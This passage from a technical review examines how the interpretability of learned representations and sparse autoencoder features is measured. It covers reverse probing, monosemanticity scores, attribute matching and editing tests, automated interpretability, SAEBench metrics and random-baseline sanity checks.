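To test whether the choice of axes matters, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a supervised AlexNet, and the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above a rotated representation, they reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The network's units were therefore much easier to name than arbitrary directions, even though accuracy barely depended on the axes. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns what the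 data alone can determine. The architecture can also favour some axes, for instance by applying ReLU to each unit separately.

### Predicting clusters from labels

In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi reverse the usual linear probe. They sort the representations of ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters with k-means, then train a linear predictor to guess each photograph's cluster from all its labels together. The score is the mutual information between clusters and labels:

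I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels)

H(cluster) is the uncertainty about a photograph's cluster before knowing its labels, and H(cluster | labels) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The predictor's errors on photographs it wasn't trained on provide an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. A poor predictor makes this estimate too high, so the score tends to understate the information the labels give about the cluster.

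Suppose an encoder sorts pictures into four equal-sized clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Without the labels, the uncertainty about which cluster a picture belongs to is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Colour and shape together determine the cluster, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information I is ln 4. Shape alone leaves two equally likely clusters, so I = ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

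This method can find combinations that a linear probe misses. For example, a two-dimensional representation might place red squares at the top left, blue squares at the bottom left, blue circles at the top right and red circles at the bottom right. A vertical line separates the shapes, but no straight line separates red from blue. In a similar illustration by Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, the probe for colour has an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. The reverse score is still ln 4, because "red" and "square" together identify one cluster.

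The real test used ImageNet's own 1,000 categories as labels, plus about 1,300 others for objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and photographic style. Most of the additional labels came from classifiers trained on other labelled datasets. The table compares some of the encoders. Linear accuracy is the usual ImageNet probe accuracy in percent, and normalised mutual information (NMI) is I rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

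| Encoder | Network | Linear accuracy | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBoW | ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 |
| MoCo v3 | Vision transformer | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| DINO | Vision transformer | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Supervised | Vision transformer | – | 94.4 |

With ResNet-50, DINO had higher linear accuracy than MoCo v3 but scored 2.7 points lower on NMI. A representation that is better for classification can therefore have clusters that are harder to describe with labels. But with a vision transformer, DINO was ahead on both measures, so the ResNet-50 result doesn't show that DINO's training method generally produces less interpretable clusters. The transformer comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because DINO trained for 800 passes through the data and MoCo v3 for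 300.

Repeating the clustering five times changed these self-supervised scores by only about 0.1 points. But each row describes one trained model, and the random seed greatly affected disentanglement scores, so a gap of a point or two might disappear if the models were retrained.

The scores also depend heavily on ImageNet's categories. For MoCo v3, ImageNet's labels alone gave an NMI of 67.7, and adding labels for materials raised it by only 0.2. For the original MoCo, ImageNet's labels gave 47.7, and materials added 2.9. So newer encoders score higher largely because their clusters are closer to ImageNet's categories. Testing with ImageNet's labels also gives the supervised networks an unfair advantage, since they were trained on them.

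I rises with the number of clusters, so comparisons between encoders must use the same number for each. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi tried up to 3,000 clusters and found mostly the same ranking from 1,000 upwards, though BYOL caught up with the leaders. They also considered whether a test based on clusters favours encoders that use clustering in training. Such encoders tended to score well relative to their accuracy, but MoCo v3, one of the best, uses contrastive learning rather than clustering.

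The predictors were less successful on ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of photographs of objects. When Laina, Asano and Vedaldi used the predictors trained on ImageNet to guess the clusters of ObjectNet photographs, OBoW's NMI fell from 64.8 to 27.5. They left out ImageNet's human labels in this comparison. Part of the fall may come from the classifiers that supplied the labels, which could also be less accurate on unusual photographs. Still, a description of a cluster that works on ImageNet may not work elsewhere.

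### Two scores for single features

Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) note in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that there is no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. Two of the existing scores are the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which doesn't need labels, and the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which does.

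Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced MS. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different images, aₙ is the feature's activity on image n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the two images according to a separate encoder. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 on each of two parrots and 0.2 on a ruler. If the similarity is 0.9 between the parrots and 0.1 between the ruler and each parrot, the score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/1.4 = 0.67. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature active on 1% of images couldn't score above about 0.0001, yet the paper reports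 scores of up to 1.00.

In one study, 71 participants saw two sets of images and chose the one that seemed more focused on a single concept. Their choices matched MS 79.0% of the time. The match was 93.5% when the two scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, but only 55.7% when they were less than 0.1 apart. MS is therefore good at separating very clear features from very unclear ones, but of little use for close comparisons.

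Pach and colleagues also found that wider dictionaries had higher scores. In one comparison on CLIP's last layer, the highest score rose from 0.57 for a dictionary as wide as the layer to 1.00 for one 64 times as wide. But the highest score tends to rise by chance alone when there are more features. A feature that is active on only two nearly identical photographs could score close to 1.

MS also depends on the choice of separate encoder. Filus and Pokuciński found an average similarity between photographs of 0.52 with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3. MS was correspondingly higher with CLIP, so scores from different encoders aren't comparable. Their alternative measures the similarity of two images by how many of the autoencoder's features they both activate, so it needs no outside encoder. Similar images may also activate overlapping features in an untrained autoencoder, so this score should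 at least be compared with that baseline.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, developed FMS for language models. It measures how well one feature predicts a labelled concept and whether other features could replace or improve on it. If A is the accuracy of the best single feature, B is the accuracy of the best remaining feature once A's feature is gone, and G is the average gain from adding more features, then for each concept

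FMS = A × [2(A − B) + (1 − G)] / 2

For A = 0.9, B = 0.6 and G = 0.03, the score is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.97)/2 = 0.71.

If half the texts contain the concept and no feature carries information about it, then A = B = 0.5 and G = 0, so the score is 0.25. Härle and colleagues report an average of 0.27 for ordinary sparse autoencoders and 0.52 for a version that learns some of its features from labels. On balanced data, 0.27 is barely above the score for uninformative features. But informative features can score about as low if a concept is spread over many of them. For example, A = B = 0.7 and G = 0.2 give 0.28. Interpreting the score therefore also requires the accuracy.

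### Matching groups of features to attributes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match features to labels and also run a test that changes the images. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 representations of images from CUB and COCO. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

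One way to measure how closely a feature matches a labelled attribute is to compare the images where the feature is on, meaning its activity is above zero, with the images that have the attribute. The F1 score measures this match as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images with the feature on that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute where the feature is on).

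Matching each attribute to one feature would give too low a score if the autoencoder has split the concept across several features. Suppose that ten birds have a striped breast. Feature A is on for five of them and no other birds, and feature B is on for another four and one plain bird. A alone has an F1 score of 0.67 and B alone 0.53. If we count the attribute as present whenever either feature is on, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9.

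Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds such groups one feature at a time:

1. Pick the feature that best matches the attribute.
2. Set aside the images that this feature already covers.
3. Pick the feature that best matches the remaining images with the attribute.
4. Stop when another feature no longer improves F1, or when the group has three features.

In steps 1 and 3, the recommended version gives precision more weight than recall, because later features can find the images that earlier ones missed. MATCHScore is the average F1 over all attributes. Groups of features consistently scored higher than single features, but every type of autoencoder scored well below a linear probe trained on the original representation. The representation therefore contains attribute information that small groups of features don't capture.

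A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches an attribute by luck. If each random feature has a 0.1% chance of appearing to match an attribute, the chance that at least one does is 12% with 128 independent features and 98% with 4,096. Klotz and colleagues confirmed that the scores of untrained autoencoders rise with size. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size from each trained autoencoder's score, which makes comparisons between dictionaries fairer.

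### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a label without encoding the labelled concept. Klotz and colleagues show the four photographs that most activated a feature matched to "sports ball". All were related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. The feature seems to respond to tennis. Tennis usually appears with a ball, so matching on ordinary photographs, however many, would not fully separate the two concepts.

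One can separate them by removing the ball and leaving everything else in place. Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute. For birds, the model might change a plain breast to a spotted one without changing the bird, pose or background. For scenes, it removes all objects of one kind. After checks, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

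For each pair, they check whether any feature in the matched group is on before and after the edit. A group that switches on counts as +1, one that switches off as −1, and one that doesn't change as 0. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change for the added attribute and Δ_rem the average change for the removed one. Suppose that 100 birds change from plain to spotted. The "spotted" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add = 0.35. The "plain" group switches off in 30 pairs and on in 10, so Δ_rem = −0.20. The score is 0.55. A perfect autoencoder would score 2 on the birds but only 1 on the scenes, where nothing is added.

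The edits are imperfect. Klotz and colleagues examined every scene pair they kept, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind check of 150 unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly one in ten unflagged pairs may be wrong. A feature might also respond to traces that the editing model leaves in the image. Editing photographs without changing any attribute would show how often features switch because of these traces alone.

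Klotz and colleagues measured how often the groups for attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off, and found rates of 12% for scenes and 21% for birds. They consider these rates low, but the rate for birds means about one unrelated group in five changed, which is a noticeable side effect. This shouldn't raise TAPAScore much if groups switch on about as often as they switch off, since the changes then cancel out.

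### Sanity checks on the scores

To test the scores, Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activity. A measure of whether features match human concepts should be lower for the untrained autoencoder and for random activity. They also tested MS, FMS and CKNNA. CKNNA measures how well the autoencoder's code preserves which images are close together in the original representation. The table summarises the results for CLIP.

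| Score | Untrained autoencoder | Random activity |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Near zero | Near zero |
| MS | Little change | Little change |
| FMS, birds | Little change | Little change |
| FMS, scenes | Lower | Lower |
| CKNNA | Higher | Lower |

CKNNA's failure isn't surprising, because random weights can preserve distances quite well without producing understandable features. CKNNA can show that an autoencoder has kept the structure of the representation, but not that people can name its features. FMS may do badly on birds partly because it uses accuracy. The average bird has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so a predictor that always answers "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. Without balanced test data, that accuracy alone would give an FMS of about 0.45.

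Klotz and colleagues got their MS result by averaging over all features, and they acknowledge that MS wasn't designed to score a whole autoencoder. The result doesn't change the finding that MS agrees with people on individual features. But an average MS can't show that training has made an autoencoder more interpretable, and random baselines have caused similar problems for scores in language models.

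### Larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features in four types of autoencoder. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each image, while BatchTopK fixes only the total for a batch of images. Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The table shows the results for groups of features on CLIP's representations of birds, after subtracting the untrained baseline from MATCHScore.

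| Type | Best match to labels | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | 512 features | Similar pattern to matching |
| Matryoshka | 256 features | Similar pattern to matching |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 features | Roughly stable |

Larger dictionaries can match labels better but respond worse to edits, most clearly with TopK. On the scenes, matching also improved with size for all four types before levelling off, while the response to edits got worse in the larger BatchTopK and TopK dictionaries and in JumpReLU at 4,096 features. Across all configurations on the scenes, the correlation between matching and response was close to zero for groups and negative for single features. MATCHScore therefore can't replace TAPAScore, even with its correction for chance.

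Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice fits their results for CLIP better than those for DINOv2, which learned from images alone. With DINOv2, larger dictionaries usually did only slightly worse, and Matryoshka responded best to edited birds at the largest sizes. The best size may also depend on the amount of data. On birds, the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka rose as the dictionaries grew, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. An autoencoder trained on millions of varied images may need a larger dictionary than one trained on a collection of bird photographs.

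Work on language models has found benefits from larger dictionaries. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measures how differently features behave on different labelled concepts, and reports less overlap between concepts when dictionaries have about 65,000 features. This needn't conflict with the results on images, because features can separate two groups of texts without responding correctly when only one concept changes.

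### Concepts missing from the list

People recognised clusters, such as the one of babies, that had no ImageNet label, so comparing clusters with ImageNet labels misses some recognisable concepts. Bau and colleagues point out that Network Dissection has the same limitation, because it can't identify a unit's concept if Broden doesn't include it.

Missing labels can even make a better encoder score worse. Suppose the encoder with four clusters of red and blue shapes also learns to separate large shapes from small ones, a concept anyone could understand, but the labels cover only colour and shape. There are now eight clusters, so H(cluster) = ln 8, and the labels leave an uncertainty of ln 2 about the cluster. I is still ln 4, so the normalised score, I / H(cluster), falls from 1 to 2/3.

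Labels can also be wrong or too specific. Klotz and colleagues matched a group of features to "orange upperparts", but three of the four birds that activated it most had orange underparts. The features seem to track orange birds, a concept that is easy to understand but counts as a poor match. Another group correctly found striped breasts, including one on a bird labelled as not having one. Since TAPAScore tests the groups that the matching step selects, bad labels affect it too.

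A poor match between learned features and a labelled concept is weak evidence that the representation lacks information about that concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes this point about a strict form of matching, in which a single feature must be active on every example of a concept. Even if no such feature exists, several features together may cover the concept.

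The usual remedy is to label more concepts. Bau and colleagues planned to add concepts to Broden, and Laina, Asano and Vedaldi used classifiers to label ImageNet for properties that its own categories leave out. Klotz and colleagues suggest having vision-language models propose the attributes. This would be much cheaper than asking people, but the labelling model may make the same mistakes as the encoder. If both treat any tennis court as evidence of a ball, the encoder's feature will appear to match the concept "ball" very closely. People should therefore check a sample of the new labels, especially on photographs where things that usually appear together do not, such as a tennis court with no ball.

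## How are the features found by sparse autoencoders scored?

Sparse autoencoders produce far more features than anyone can inspect. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored autoencoders with up to a million. At one minute per feature, inspecting a million would take almost 17,000 hours. There is also no list of the model's true features to compare them with.

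Most of this research is on language models, which are self-supervised because they learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. A feature has an activity level at each token, and a text activates the feature if that level is above zero at at least one token.

The Anthropic researchers supported their features partly by studying chosen examples in detail, such as one for Arabic script. They also rated by hand how well a feature's activity fitted their interpretation of it, and recommended browsing the features as the best way to get a sense of them. Later papers proposing new kinds of autoencoder mostly compared how accurately each one reconstructed the representation with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active feature. It could do this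 by having a separate entry for each input, which would explain nothing.

### The automated interpretability score

Language models can do the describing and the checking. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, trace the idea to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older model GPT-2. Karvonen and colleagues use this version:

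1. Run the model and the autoencoder on about 2 million tokens of text, and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model some texts that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Assemble 14 test texts. Two are among those that activate the feature most, two come from the rest of its activity range (with stronger activity making a text more likely to be picked), and ten are random.
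4. Give a language-model judge the description and the unmarked texts, and ask which ones activate the feature.
5. Calculate the share of correct answers, and average it over 1,000 features.

Suppose a feature is active only on texts about chess. With the description "chess", the judge gets all 14 texts right. With the vague description "games and competitions", the judge gets the four chess texts right but also picks a random text about a football match. The score is still 13/14, or 93%.

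If we replace the ten random texts with texts about poker, football and other games, the precise description still scores 100%, but the vague one gets only the four chess texts right and falls to 29%, even though the feature and both descriptions are unchanged. The choice of negatives had the same effect on the scores of Laina and colleagues' image clusters. Paulo and colleagues say that researchers need better ways to select texts that don't activate a feature.

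The score also depends on the mix of texts. In SAEBench, a judge who always answers "not active" scores 10/14, or 0.71. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.84 for a widely used autoencoder with 65,000 features, which is less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score.

Descriptions can also be too narrow. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If all the test texts were random, probably none would mention either. The description "Socrates" would get a perfect score, because the judge would correctly answer "not active" every time. SAEBench reduces this problem by including four activating texts. But if two of them mention Socrates and two mention Los Angeles, the description "Socrates" still scores 12/14,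 or 86%.

Paulo and colleagues found that a feature's description can be too narrow or too broad, depending on which texts are used to write it. Descriptions based only on the most activating texts were specific but missed many weaker cases, while those based on the feature's whole activity range covered more cases but were sometimes too general to be useful. To measure both errors, they tested each description on 100 activating texts, drawn evenly from all levels of activity, and 100 non-activating texts.

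They call this kind of test detection and compare it with several alternatives. The table gives each test's estimated cost for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, and its correlation with human ratings.

| Method | Task | Cost | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Say which texts activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
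| Simulation | Predict the activity at every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | Measure the similarity of description and text | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and detection can reveal different faults in a description. If the chess feature is active on the word "queen" in chess texts, the description "the word queen" may do well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right token. It should do worse on detection if the test includes texts about monarchs.

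People rated 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activity. These ratings measure how plausible a description seems, not whether a person could use it to predict the feature's activity on new texts. The automated score is closer to a measure of that predictive use.

A feature with a low score can still be comprehensible. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple theme, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases they propose intervention scoring, which increases the feature's activity while the model writes. The score is how much more probable the judge finds the description after reading the resulting text than after reading the model's normal output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores,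 so a researcher who used only fuzzing would overlook some features with a clear effect on the output.

### Leaving out the description

The automated score depends on the description as well as the feature, so a clear feature can get a low score if its description is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, also object to the assumption that an understandable feature can always be described in a few words. They consider it enough that a person can tell which texts activate the feature.

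Their main test adapts the word-intrusion task from topic models. A participant sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature at a similar level, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. The feature's score is how often participants find the intruder, and random guessing would score 20%.

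Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the texts came from the feature's highest levels of activity. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

Language models then did the same task. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, compared with 0.64 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8b. Fuzzing and detection, which use written descriptions, reached 0.69 and 0.50. The features were mostly easier for people than for the language models, which suggests the models weren't relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice.

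This is good evidence that a capable language model can stand in for these two researchers, but weaker evidence that it can stand in for other people, since the two raters had designed the task. Each feature's human score also came from only 10 to 20 tasks. With 15 tasks, the score of a feature with a true accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's.

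The intruders also make the task easy, as random negatives do. An intruder for the chess feature would rarely be about another game, so a participant could identify it just by noticing that the other four texts are about games.

In a variant of the task, all five texts activate the feature, but one activates it at a different level. If a feature represents a yes-or-no concept, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and accuracy should be near the 20% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 70b reached 51% when four texts came from the top tenth of the activity range and the intruder came from the bottom tenth. It reached about 13% when the levels were reversed. The weak examples therefore often differ recognisably from the strong ones, which is another reason to distrust labels based on top examples.

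Paulo and Belrose also tried a much faster test that doesn't use a large language model and is similar to Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's automatic score for images. A small network measures whether a new text is more similar to activating or non-activating examples. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores, perhaps because the network compares whole texts and gives little weight to the highlighted tokens.

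### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders on eight metrics, one of which is the automated interpretability score. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, mostly on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Chanin calls it the de facto standard, although his audit found some of its metrics unreliable.

**Loss recovered** measures reconstruction. One replaces the model's representation with the autoencoder's version and checks how well the model still predicts the next token:

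loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the reconstruction replaces the representation, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the representation. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the score is (3.2 − 8.0)/(3.0 − 8.0) = 0.96. The score tests one part of faithfulness, whether the features together preserve the information the model uses for prediction, but not whether anyone can understand them.

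**Sparse probing** starts from a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. It picks the k features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a probe on only those features. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets. As with any probe, high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

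The sparsity penalty encourages a fault called **feature absorption**. Every pig is a mammal, so it is redundant for both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature to be active on the word "pig". The autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by learning "pig" and "mammals except pigs" instead. If someone then labels the second feature "mammal", the label will be wrong only for pigs.

SAEBench tests for this with the first letters of words. For each letter, a probe on the original representation finds the direction that stands for "starts with S", for example. One then measures how much of this direction comes from the main "starts with S" features and how much from others:

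absorption = other features' contribution / (main + other features' contribution)

If the main feature contributes 3 for the word "snake" and a "snake" feature contributes 6, absorption is 6/9 = 0.67. SAEBench reports 1 minus the average absorption, so higher is better. The metric is relevant to comprehensibility because it detects exceptions that make a feature's simple label misleading. But spelling is a narrow test, and absorption may be more or less common for other concepts.

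The other four metrics change the features and measure what happens.

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether a few features contain all of an unwanted concept. In one example, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns a mixture of profession and gender. They set the features most closely tied to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations:

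SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

Here A is the accuracy at predicting profession, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the best possible is 95%, the score is 15/35 = 0.43. To score well, an autoencoder has to store most of the gender information in those features and the profession information in other features.

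**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** extends this to several classes without needing a biased dataset. Researchers train one probe per profession, set the features for "accountant" to zero and see which probes get worse. If the accountant probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.18. (The formula printed in *SAEBench* has the opposite sign, which would give better autoencoders lower scores.) SCR and TPP measure disentanglement using labelled concepts instead of known factors. They are based on the classifiers' behaviour rather than the language model's, so they don't show what role the features play in the language model's computation.

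**RAVEL** tests the language model's behaviour. The model completes sentences such as "Paris is in the country of". Researchers copy the values of selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. If the country changes in 70% of cases and the other facts stay the same in 80%, the score is 0.75.

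Success on RAVEL is stronger evidence that the model uses the features than a probe's accuracy is, because changing the features changes the model's answers. But an algorithm selects the features using 7,000 labelled examples. Nobody has to recognise a "country" feature by looking at it, so a high score doesn't show that people can understand the features.

**Unlearning** measures whether the features help remove dangerous knowledge. Researchers find features that are often active on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, then set them to negative values whenever they activate. They try several settings, keep those that preserve at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions, and report the lowest accuracy on questions about dangerous biology. This measures practical control, so features that no one could name might still do well.

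### When the metrics disagree

Karvonen and colleagues found that an autoencoder could reconstruct well but do badly on other metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries, reconstructed slightly worse than some rivals but led on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and the automated interpretability score, but they made absorption and SCR worse for most types of autoencoder.

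A likely reason is that larger dictionaries split broad concepts into narrower ones. A feature for "chess openings" may be easier to describe than one for "chess", which would raise the automated score. But removing everything about chess then requires finding more features. So a researcher who wants to label single features could reasonably prefer a larger dictionary than one who wants to remove a whole concept.

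*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the automated interpretability scores of 90 autoencoders with how well their features worked for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the representation to change what the model writes. A language model scored the steering by judging whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers kept only the features that worked best for steering.

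### Newer tests

Two suites from 2026 address gaps in SAEBench. Because SAEBench has no list of true features to check against, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial representations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a broader feature is. They then train autoencoders on these representations and check how closely the learned directions match the true ones and whether each feature is active at the right times.

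Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both despite poor reconstruction, which matches SAEBench's results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the suite as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is less informative, because real models may not store concepts as single directions. The artificial features also have no meanings, so the suite can't test whether people would understand them.

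Zhang and Wang scored more than 600 autoencoders on real language models. They argue that a good dictionary should have one feature per concept, one concept per feature, no important concepts missing, no unused features and only a few features active at once. In their main new metric, DAME, a judge reads a feature's description and three texts on which the feature has low, medium and high activity, then tries to rank the texts by activity. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. Unlike detection, DAME tests whether a description accounts for how active a feature is.

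DAME also reports that judges ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for the most activity, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, but it matters because SAEBench's average counts every feature equally, while someone explaining a particular output will encounter those in the top quarter most often.

Zhang and Wang also look for features that duplicate one another. In one dictionary, a feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "their". They were rarely active together, and each could have a clear, accurate description. But the two features had similar directions, and adding either one to the representation made the model more likely to write "aim". The automated interpretability score would not reveal this overlap, because it is calculated for each feature separately.

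## Are the scores for sparse autoencoders reliable?

A score for learned features should be clearly lower for an autoencoder that had no chance to learn them, and it should barely change when someone repeats the measurement. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested the usual scores in both ways, and several failed.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues restricted either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained three handicapped versions as baselines:

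- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, a random direction determines what activates each feature. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

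The experiments used the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features, with about 160 active per token. The best baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing with one feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test).

No single baseline produced all three results. The table shows the scores for the BatchTopK design.

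| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the baselines "match" full training. They made 30 comparisons for each metric, covering two designs, three model layers and several kinds of random weights, with three runs of each version. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one feature and in 20 for causal editing. With three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the versions are equal. The interpretability scores come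 from a single run with 200 features, so their variation between runs is unknown.

Still, the baselines came much closer to full training than they should have. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks, so the frozen encoder's gain over guessing was more than 60% of the gain from full training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

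A sparse autoencoder that has failed can still score almost as well on causal editing as a fully trained one. On a second language model, Llama-3-8B, one autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and had a probe accuracy of 0.5, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for full training. Part of the score is for leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing probably earns about half the maximum.

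Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random autoencoders for CLIP, this time by looking at the images that activated their features. Some trained features had clearer themes, but many in the middle layers were ambiguous. They gave no score for this comparison, so it has the usual weaknesses of visual inspection.

### What a soft-frozen decoder can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most surprising results, but it is also the least restricted baseline. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that a given feature lies within reach of any random starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the decoder must work by efficiently combining nearly random directions.

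But a learned direction can contain much of a feature without coinciding with it. If r is the starting direction, the decoder can learn

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 v

where v is any direction at right angles to r. If v is a true feature, d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The next table shows what happened as the limit became looser. All the versions started from directions spread evenly over the space.

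| Minimum similarity to start | Possible similarity to v | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

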